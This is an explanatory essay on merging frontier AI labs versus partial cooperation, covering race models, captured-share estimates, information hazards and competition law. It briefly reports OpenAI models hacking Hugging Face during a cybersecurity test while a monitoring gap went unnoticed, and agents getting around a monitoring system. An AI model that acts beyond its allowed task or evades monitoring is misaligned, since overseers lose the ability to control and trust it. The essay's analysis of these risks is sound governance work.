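# Partial consolidation of AI development: shared safety research, joint testing and pooled compute

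## What merging AI laboratories is meant to make safer

Consolidation means bringing the training of the most capable AI models under one organisation with a single chain of command. Several rival companies train such models today, and some plans for governing AI would replace their separate efforts with a single project. In partial consolidation, developers or states pool some functions, such as research, testing, computing power or a secure site, while separate developers keep training their own models. Anyone designing a partial arrangement needs to know what a full merger would achieve and what its drawbacks would be.

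A frontier developer is a company or project that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Three American companies lead in late 2026. The firm Artificial Analysis gives many models the same tests and combines each model's results into one score. Its 17 November ranking, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

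How many others belong on the list depends on the measure. On Arena, a website where users compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, Meta's Muse Wonder was tied for third place with a Google model at the end of November, according to ITHome's weekly ranking, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese models there, from Moonshot and Alibaba, ranked between 22nd and 27th but trailed the leader by only about 40 points in 1,500. The gaps are wider on harder tests. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the leading model 58 points, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, and the best models already available for download 32.

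Full consolidation could happen if the existing projects merged or if all but the leading one shut down. Either would probably need government support. A merger of only the American companies would leave out the Chinese ones, so full consolidation by merger would have to be worldwide.

### The six benefits

Advocates of merging AI laboratories mainly hope to reduce racing. A developer that spends three extra months testing a model gives its rivals three months to release a better one. Each company may therefore cut its safety work short, even if all of them would prefer that everyone took longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also raise standards, but he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a new Anthropic flagship on 9 November, three Google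 models between the 10th and the 18th, and an OpenAI release on the 17th. A company that took another month for testing would have seen two competitors release models in that time, though the dates don't prove that anyone skipped a test.

A merged project would also have a longer lead, giving it more time to be cautious. A developer can slow down only until the next competitor catches up. In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities, and alignment is how reliably the model does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies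 are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, merging the American companies would extend the lead from a few months to up to a year.

How much safety the extra time provides depends on what the developer stops. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model understates the effect a little. A long lead is therefore useful mostly to a project willing to halt its capabilities research as well as its next big training run.

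Merging AI laboratories should leave fewer targets for theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, has the model without paying to train it. When several developers hold weights of similar value behind separate defences, a thief needs to get through only the weakest. Those defences take a lot of work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) lists what Amodei reported for Anthropic: training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, dealing with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and gradually replacing outside software with its own. Every other frontier developer has to do comparable work separately or remain easier to steal from.

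Merging is also meant to spread safety knowledge. A company that finds out how its models misbehave may have commercial reasons to keep quiet, or may not think to tell anyone, whereas a single organisation can share the finding with every team that trains models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, recounts how OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a common message board, and noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Other developers that run many AI agents at once could have the same gap in their monitoring. In a merged laboratory, one team's discovery of the gap would prompt a check everywhere. But if the laboratory used a single monitoring system, anything that system missed could go unnoticed in every team.

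Merging would free resources for safety work, because rival companies repeat one another's most expensive steps. Instead of three companies each pretraining a flagship model, a merged project could train one and move the spare staff and compute (specialised chips and time on them) to safety research. Anthropic has made a similar transfer on its own. UA.News reports that dozens of its engineers have moved from expanding its models' capabilities to safety-related teams, and that more than 100 other employees are following. A merged project could move staff whose work had been duplicated without losing ground to a competitor. However, its managers would still have to choose to do so, and they could as easily put the savings into a bigger training run.

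Lastly, a single management could stop every lab in the merger with one order. Anthropic's delay held up only its own training run, and Amodei himself concludes that only law will secure compliance across the industry. The merged labs would also no longer need to check on each other. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the planned start of the training run and its postponement. Competitors who cannot verify a pause have little reason to match it. The order would not bind labs outside the merger, so an American project could not use it to stop work in China.

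### Hadshar and Davidson's doubts

The fullest attempt to weigh these benefits against the drawbacks is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2024 and updated in March 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do the full range of work humans do. Hadshar and Davidson label the piece a rough research note, and it contains reasoning but no data. They examine how racing, power and information security would change if Western AGI development, which in practice means American development, had one project instead of several.

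A merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and government rules could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies look for flaws in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to win customers who can tell which products are safer.

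Amodei's essay offers evidence for this race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. This is one chief executive's recollection, and it makes his own strategy look good, but the mechanism is specific and believable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race on safety, so its rivals speed up in both races. He also thinks the standard Anthropic aims for is far too low. If he is right, better practices spread while the time left to apply them shrinks, and Hadshar and Davidson themselves say it is unclear what the net effect is.

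Hadshar and Davidson's view that regulating the bad effects of racing seemed "pretty feasible" has held up less well so far. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and that a revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum standard. But two years after Hadshar and Davidson wrote, the United States had still not put rules of that strength into force. They had listed the difficulty of good regulation, especially for such a new risk, among the ways they might be wrong.

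Racing between the United States and China is harder to call. The important quantity, in their account, is the size of the American lead. A country far ahead can afford to slow down, so pooling all Western chips in one project could, oddly, reduce racing by speeding the leader up. Several things could cancel that gain:

- China might centralise in response, and might do so faster and more efficiently.
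- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive.
- China might try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- A project that politicians had justified as the way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, offers a counterargument. Chinese companies learn from American models, partly by training on their outputs and partly by stealing algorithms, so slower American progress leaves them less to copy. This supports merging only if the merged project goes slower. If it used its pooled chips to go faster, Chinese companies would have better models and algorithms to copy.

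Hadshar and Davidson write that a single project could help information security because it would have fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on them, and probably access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign services might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. Some exposure grows with the number of projects and some with total size, such as the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several modest ones. The government could also supply strong security to several separate companies, or require it of them.

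They do not think anyone can say whether a merger would make theft less likely overall, but they expect the effect to depend on the thief. A harder target would shut out weaker groups, while China, which has more skill and a stronger motive, would keep trying. A merger is therefore more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China. Having fewer targets would help less against the Chinese state, but would keep most of its benefit against criminals or terrorists.

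The clearest objection to merging the laboratories into a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing inside it. It would have less reason to sell its best systems cheaply and quickly, so the rest of the world would have worse access to them. It would also be closer to the government, because the president could give it attention that several projects would have to share. At the extreme, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control.

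To limit the project's power, many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and rules could bar it from political lobbying or buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would hold. Competing companies must sell access to survive, whereas a monopoly would do so because of a policy, which is easier to reverse than competitive pressure. The two had seen no plan with a robust, concrete answer to what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

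They think nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that it would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power. This conclusion depends mostly on two judgements. The first is that merging would not much reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, since it would probably intensify the contest with China. The second is that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent, which they note is lower than many people's estimate. A reader who puts that chance much higher, and who doubts that governments will regulate several companies well, could accept nearly all of the analysis and still favour a merger.

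Hadshar and Davidson also reject the argument that a merger is inevitable and the only useful question is how to do it well. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both still cover their costs. Governments can get involved through contracts and partnerships without taking over. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either arrangement is run, and they suggest some mixtures. A central project might do only pretraining and safety testing and share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Alternatively, separate companies might need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

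### The case for a temporary monopoly

Forethought's later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), takes the opposite view. It says the most desirable feasible option is a project sponsored and meaningfully overseen by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. This view is also tentative, and the note describes itself as work in progress on a line of research that its author does not plan to continue.

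The safety argument for merging laboratories depends on the merged developer having a monopoly, even a short one. Forethought expects AI systems to do much of the work of AI research at some point, which could make capability rise very fast. Mistakes would be most dangerous during this period, and a developer with competitors close behind would find it hardest to stop. A monopolist could slow down, and Forethought thinks that even a pause of a few months could be "hugely valuable". A monopolist could also bring forward the less dangerous uses of AI, forbid certain especially dangerous ones, and secure its model weights more easily.

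Forethought would accept AGI arriving sooner in exchange for that control. To get decisively ahead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, which would speed up AGI's arrival. Many people who favour merging want it to slow development down. Forethought is betting that a fast approach with the ability to stop at the dangerous stretch is safer than a slower approach without it.

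The note also names concentration of power as a cost, alongside bureaucracy and lost innovation. Its remedy is to involve several governments, so that no single country controls the result and each has reason to insist on checks against the others. This at least partly answers Hadshar and Davidson's question about who would restrain a project with no rivals, because a government that can withdraw its money, or withhold equipment the project needs, is a more credible restraint than an internal rule. The answer is weaker if the United States dominates the coalition, and Forethought expects Washington would agree only on that condition. More members also mean more places from which secrets can leak.

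Forethought concedes that such a coalition is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations would be, and that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict. Without China, the coalition's monopoly may also not last long enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead over China would allow, so he wants an international agreement that includes China. Forethought's case is strong if a few months would let researchers fix most of what is wrong with a powerful model, but if the work takes years, a monopoly among democracies would end before it was finished. Nobody has good evidence for either, and Lifland is sceptical of the companies' hope that AI itself will speed up the research.

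### Arrangements short of a merger

The arrangements that stop short of one project each pool something different:

- Information sharing between companies pools warnings about dangerous behaviour, attacks and failed safeguards, and sometimes the standards that members agree to follow.
- Joint safety research pools researchers, methods and results.
- Government testing institutes pool the skill and equipment needed for evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.
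- Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with standing access to a developer's internal models, records and staff, pool knowledge of what goes on inside a company. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with some.
- Pooled compute gives safety researchers from different organisations a common stock of chips and time on them.
- A single high-security site pools buildings, guards and networks, while the developers inside keep their own teams and their own models.

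## How to estimate the share of that benefit a looser arrangement keeps

Each of these arrangements keeps part of what a full merger would achieve, and captured share puts a number on that part. It divides the safety an arrangement adds by the safety a merger would add:

captured share = (safety with the arrangement − safety with no arrangement) ÷ (safety after a merger − safety with no arrangement)

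Safety here means the probability that AI development does not end in disaster. Suppose that probability is 40 per cent if developers carry on separately, 55 per cent if they do safety research together, and 90 per cent if they merge. Joint research adds 15 points and a merger would add 50, so joint research captures 30 per cent of the benefit of merging.

The calculation needs all three states: no arrangement, joint research and merger. Comparing joint research only with the merger would credit it with 55 of the merger's 90 points, or 61 per cent, although most of that safety would exist without any arrangement. Comparing it only with no arrangement would show a gain of 15 points but leave out the further 35 that a merger would bring. The no-arrangement state also has to include whatever developers would do anyway, such as Anthropic's six-week delay.

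The share can be negative if an arrangement makes things worse, or greater than one if competition between separate companies raises standards that a monopoly would let slip. The share is of little use to anyone who thinks a merger would add almost no safety, which is close to Hadshar and Davidson's view, because any small gain then counts as a huge share. It also leaves out the danger of concentrated power, which a designer has to weigh separately.

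### A race model simple enough to solve by hand

Nobody can observe these probabilities, so the estimates for the three states have to come from judgement or from a model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, offers a model that takes a few lines of algebra.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

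A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. How much skill matters compared with cutting corners depends on μ. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. That point is decisive if capabilities differ by half a point and nearly useless if they differ by ten.

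In the simplest case no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The teams are in identical positions, so all choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. The equilibrium follows from asking whether one team would gain by lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε:

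1. The cut changes the winner only if the team's capability was less than ε below that of its best rival. Every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely, so the chance of this is ε/μ.
2. When the cut does change the winner, the team gets an expected s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of e·s. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore ε·e·s/μ.
3. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
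4. At equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so e·s/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(n·e).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full result is s = min(1, μ/(n·e)), which matches the paper's formula. The derivation assumes at least one rival. A single team has none and chooses s = 1 for any μ, so a full merger is completely safe in this model. This overstates the safety of a merger, since a real monopoly could still make mistakes.

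With μ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, each team chooses s = 2/5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If two of the five merge, four teams remain and s rises to 0.5. The gain is 0.1 out of a possible 0.6, so the captured share is one sixth. If all five stay separate but enmity falls by half, s rises to 0.8 and the captured share is two thirds.

In this model, halving enmity captures four times as much of the benefit as merging two of five teams, for any μ small enough that neither change raises s to 1. With n teams the ratio is n − 1. The shares themselves depend on μ. At μ = 1 the five teams choose s = 0.2, and merging two of them captures one sixteenth of the benefit, while halving enmity captures one quarter.

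The comparison doesn't show which change is easier to make. Nobody has a scale for enmity, and rivals might find it easier to merge two companies than to halve how much all five mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Splitting the winnings should also help, because a loser who gets a large part of the prize minds losing less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which players choose when to deploy. A catastrophe hurts everyone equally, so the harm cancels out when players decide whether to move first, and they may race even when the expected result is bad for them. Agreeing to give the losers a large enough share of the prize removes the incentive to move first. The two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a term for the winner's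 advantage that has the same effect as enmity, because a country that loses safely gets 1 minus that advantage.

### Making safety cheaper

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one unit of safety always costs one unit of speed. Much joint research aims to lower that price, the safety tax, so it helps to add a factor k for it. This is an extension of their model and does not appear in their paper. Let a team's score be its capability minus k·s. Cutting safety by ε now improves the score by k·ε, so the expected benefit of the cut becomes ε·k·e·s/μ, while the cost stays at ε/n. The equilibrium is

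s = min(1, μ/(n·e·k)).

Enmity and the safety tax appear only as the product e·k, so lowering the tax has the same effect as lowering enmity by the same proportion. In the five-team example, research that halves the tax raises s from 0.4 to 0.8, which captures two thirds of the benefit. Research that cuts the tax by a fifth raises s to 0.5, as much as merging two of the five teams. Cutting both the tax and enmity by a fifth raises s to 0.625, which captures three eighths of the benefit, slightly more than the sum of what each cut captures alone.

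That is probably too optimistic. In the model, each team below full safety gives up k·s = μ/(n·e) units of speed, however much speed each unit of safety requires. When safety requires less speed, every team still gives up the same amount and uses the whole improvement to become safer. Real companies might use some of it to go faster.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this problem in a 2022 working paper, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned their model into an interactive tool. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with a puzzling scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

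The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. After the breakthrough, a company can build an equally capable system more safely or a more capable one at the old level of risk, and competition pushes it towards the second choice. People who use seat belts and bicycle helmets usually offset only part of the safety gain by taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation argues that competition between AI companies can cancel all of it.

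The exception is a company that already operates at the limit of performance, where more capability is prohibitively expensive. It cannot use cheaper safety to go faster, so the improvement makes it safer. Shared research may therefore help most with the least careful companies. Careful companies still have room to speed up, so only very large improvements are certain to make them safer. Total risk could even rise, but only if two restrictive assumptions both hold, which Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice.

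All of this is theory, and no one has measured how much of a safety improvement AI companies convert into capability, but a designer can still work with a range. If the five teams use half the gain from a halved tax to go faster, s rises to 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the captured share falls from two thirds to one third. If they use three quarters of the gain that way, the research does no better than a merger of two teams.

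A newer model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), gives some reason for optimism. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Faster safety research widens the range of conditions in which the firms hold each other to a safe pace, partly because a firm that pauses doesn't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. But even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, there can still be an equilibrium in which both race.

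### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model for teams that know their own capabilities, and for teams that know everyone's. The no-information case is always the safest. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with μ = 2, and measures each captured share against a baseline of five teams with the same information.

| What teams know | Safety, five teams | After two merge | After enmity halves | Captured share, merging two | Captured share, halving enmity |
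|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 17% | 67% |
| Their own capability | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 10% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 9% | 33% |

A team that knows it is weak has reason to skimp on safety, because it can't hope to win otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, a race between two strong teams can be just as dangerous. The leader's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by e. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is 0.1 points ahead chooses 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect of public knowledge an information hazard, a harm that comes from knowing something true.

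An arrangement can therefore reduce safety by revealing too much. If five teams start out ignorant and an agreement only publishes their capabilities, s falls from 0.40 to 0.33 and the captured share is about −12 per cent. If the agreement also halves enmity, s reaches 0.55 and the share is a quarter, compared with two thirds if it halved enmity without publishing capabilities.

Frontier companies can learn about one another's capabilities by testing released models and reading public rankings, though they know less about models that rivals keep in-house. Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information case in 2013 by pointing out that nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would work. That defence is weaker now, so the lower rows of the table are probably closer to the industry's position. In those rows, halving enmity still does much better than merging two teams, but both changes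 do less than in the top row.

The danger of openness also depends on how strongly performance determines who wins the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck, and call the strength of the link between performance and victory "decisiveness". In their simulations, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above it. At 6, a team that leads by a tenth of the whole safety range wins about 65 per cent of the time. In a less decisive race, teams gain little by cutting corners, and weak teams can see from public information that they are too far behind to bother.

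Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War as an illustration. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. Sputnik publicly showed a small but real Soviet lead, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret these cases as showing that secrecy increased the danger when the rivals were far apart and openness increased it when they were close. One historical case for each combination of secrecy and distance shows that the mechanism is plausible but does not test it.

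This is a reason for companies close together at the frontier to share information about dangers but be careful with information about how capable their models are. For example, a developer can warn its rivals that its agents found a way around a monitoring system without revealing how capable its next model will be.

There is also a strong argument for openness between companies. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once, at the same time, and cannot react to each other, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and adjust. A firm that can hide its internal models until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly. An arrangement meant to help companies pace themselves together therefore needs to let them see one another's internal progress. Without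 an understanding to go slowly, the same openness may only show each company how close the race is.

### Other recent estimates

Several economists built race models in 2026, and one of the models provides enough numbers to calculate a captured share. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets one pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 per cent.

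The common rule is a reasonable stand-in for what a merged laboratory would choose. Gan also considers a partial measure that requires every laboratory to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety, against 5 per cent in his baseline, but leaves it free to race. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 per cent, a reduction of 21.4 points out of a possible 70.9, so the partial measure captures about 30 per cent of the benefit.

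That figure depends on the scale. Gan also adds up the monthly risk into a total he calls cumulative hazard, and on that scale the same measure captures about 46 per cent. Either scale is defensible, but comparisons between arrangements have to use the same one.

Gan's results agree with the 2013 model that enmity is important. The prize for beating rivals is the main reason the laboratories in his model go so fast. Removing that prize first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The figure depends on which of the two causes of racing he removes first, and the average over both orders is 65 per cent. That average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

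Other partial measures do less. A laboratory that slows down alone gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

By contrast, if all three laboratories published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. This does not contradict the information hazard, because Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn only how strong their rivals are, whereas Gan's laboratories would also get their rivals' methods. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign competitors.

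Gan assumed his probabilities rather than deriving them. He took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that his laboratories would race at the speed he had assumed. When he shortens the 18 months to less than about 13, no strength of competition reproduces that speed.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, which supports the case for having fewer developers. But consolidation improves welfare only in some environments in the model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market.

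### What the 2013 model leaves out

The formula s = μ/(n·e) assumes that every team draws its capability from the same range. At the frontier, some companies are known to be ahead, and a lead can change behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and those who were ahead chose it less often. Players also became more likely to choose it after their opponent had. These patterns come from exploratory analyses of a simple game, and a company's board may behave differently.

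Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be more careful, but that subsidizing a developer only somewhat more productive or safety-conscious than the rest can reduce safety. An arrangement that gives its members a modest advantage could also reduce safety.

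Armstrong and colleagues also give every team the same enmity towards every other, so the formula cannot represent an agreement that covers only some of them. Suppose four American companies merge and one Chinese developer stays outside. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the two remaining teams are already completely safe and the captured share is 100 per cent. With μ = 1 they choose a safety level of 0.5, against 0.2 for five separate teams, and the share is three eighths. The value of an arrangement without China therefore depends heavily on μ, which nobody knows. The leader might also offer an outsider something in return for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a study of races between great powers, the laggard sometimes agrees not to pursue one technology in return for the leader's other discoveries, and neither side needs outside enforcement.

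The 2013 model does not include theft. A rough way to add it is to count anyone who steals an AI model's weights as another team. In the main example, a sixth team lowers s from 0.40 to 0.33, a captured share of about −11 per cent. If two of the five teams had merged, one successful theft would cancel the whole gain from the merger. This counts only the extra racing, not any attacks the thief might carry out with the model.

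The teams also cannot decide to stop. Somebody always builds the AI, and the teams choose only how carefully. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose when to stop development for good, with a risk of disaster that lasts as long as either continues. When each sees immediately that the other has stopped, they stop no earlier than a monopolist would and no later than a certain limit, which in several versions of the model is close to the monopolist's stopping point. In those versions, an arrangement that only made stopping visible would keep most of the benefit a merger offers from earlier stopping.

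If a firm takes long enough to learn that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. Somewhat faster detection can then make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

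## What competition law lets rival developers agree on, including a slower pace

Arrangements between rival developers are agreements between competitors, which face close scrutiny under competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is similar, and lists limiting technical development among the practices it forbids. A company that decides alone to release a model late breaks neither rule, because a rival can still release first and win its customers. An agreement between the two on a release date would remove that competitive pressure.

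American courts condemn some agreements without asking whether they did any harm. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could back up their safety claims, lists these as direct restraints on price, output, competitive bidding and the division of markets. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They usually apply this more lenient test to joint research because the partners make something none of them would have made alone.

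A public-safety motive is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could therefore defend a shared testing programme by showing that it gives customers better models, but they would struggle to defend a slowdown by arguing that less competition makes the world safer. One of the unnamed experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the engineers' case may bar agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

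### From sharing vulnerabilities to slowing down together

Warning rivals about vulnerabilities carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a lawyers' guide to the current dispute, the statement covered technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, costs, output, customers or strategic plans. A warning that a certain trick defeats a model's safeguards fits that description, unless it also gives the model's launch date.

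Joint safety research carries little risk under competition law, but it could raise legal problems if the partners used their meetings to discuss product plans, agreed to stop doing their own safety research, or kept the results from smaller competitors who needed them.

Shared tests could shut out smaller developers if large companies design a test that only they can afford to run. One of the Chamber's contributors points to a long history of industry groups setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, although another thinks a standards body could handle AI safety under existing law. The risk is lower if small developers help write the tests and each company decides for itself how to respond to its results.

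Under common release conditions, developers no longer decide independently whether and when to release a model. A rule that no member will release a model that gives detailed help with making a biological weapon is close to an ordinary product standard, and members could argue that it is no broader than the danger requires, whereas a rule that no member will release a new flagship model before June limits output. According to Mondaq, discussions of release timing, deployment conditions and model capabilities are much closer to the legal line than sharing information about threats.

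A joint slowdown is the legally riskiest form of cooperation. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, opponents can characterise it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Partners in a joint laboratory can point to what they have built together, but an agreement to slow down consists only of the restriction.

In 2021 the European Commission treated an agreement purely about technical development, with no price-fixing, as a cartel. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed on the size of the tanks that hold exhaust-cleaning fluid in diesel cars, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The case is a close precedent for an agreement to slow AI development, although AI companies would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a cleaner one.

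The agreements that help most in the race models are therefore the hardest to make lawfully. A common pace removed most of the danger in Gan's model. Splitting the winnings should reduce enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but American courts treat competitors who pool their profits much as they treat price-fixers. A genuine joint venture could share profits lawfully, but companies that formed one would be well on the way to a merger.

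Competition law and the economic models both favour sharing information about dangers over sharing details of how strong each company is. However, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold each other to a safe pace by watching each other's progress, and antitrust lawyers advise competitors not to share that kind of information.

### The legal tools available

The main American statute for joint research is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended to joint production and standards bodies. It requires courts to judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason. If the venture's members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement, anyone who successfully sues them under antitrust law can recover only the actual loss, instead of the usual three times the loss.

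The Act doesn't make any agreement legal, and Holland & Knight call its protection partial. The most important gap for AI is that its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict members' other research and development, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's proprietary information. Several developers could set up a joint safety laboratory under the Act, but a promise to slow their own capabilities research would fall outside it.

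Companies used to have more guidance on working with rivals. The two agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* of 2000 explained how they would analyse a partnership. Mondaq's *Out With the Old, In With the Statutes and Caselaw Again* notes that the guidelines included "safety zones", which gave participants some certainty that the agencies would not challenge them. Research partnerships qualified for one of these zones if at least three independent rivals had the assets to do similar work. To qualify, a partnership of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have had to argue that companies such as Meta and Moonshot were capable enough to count.

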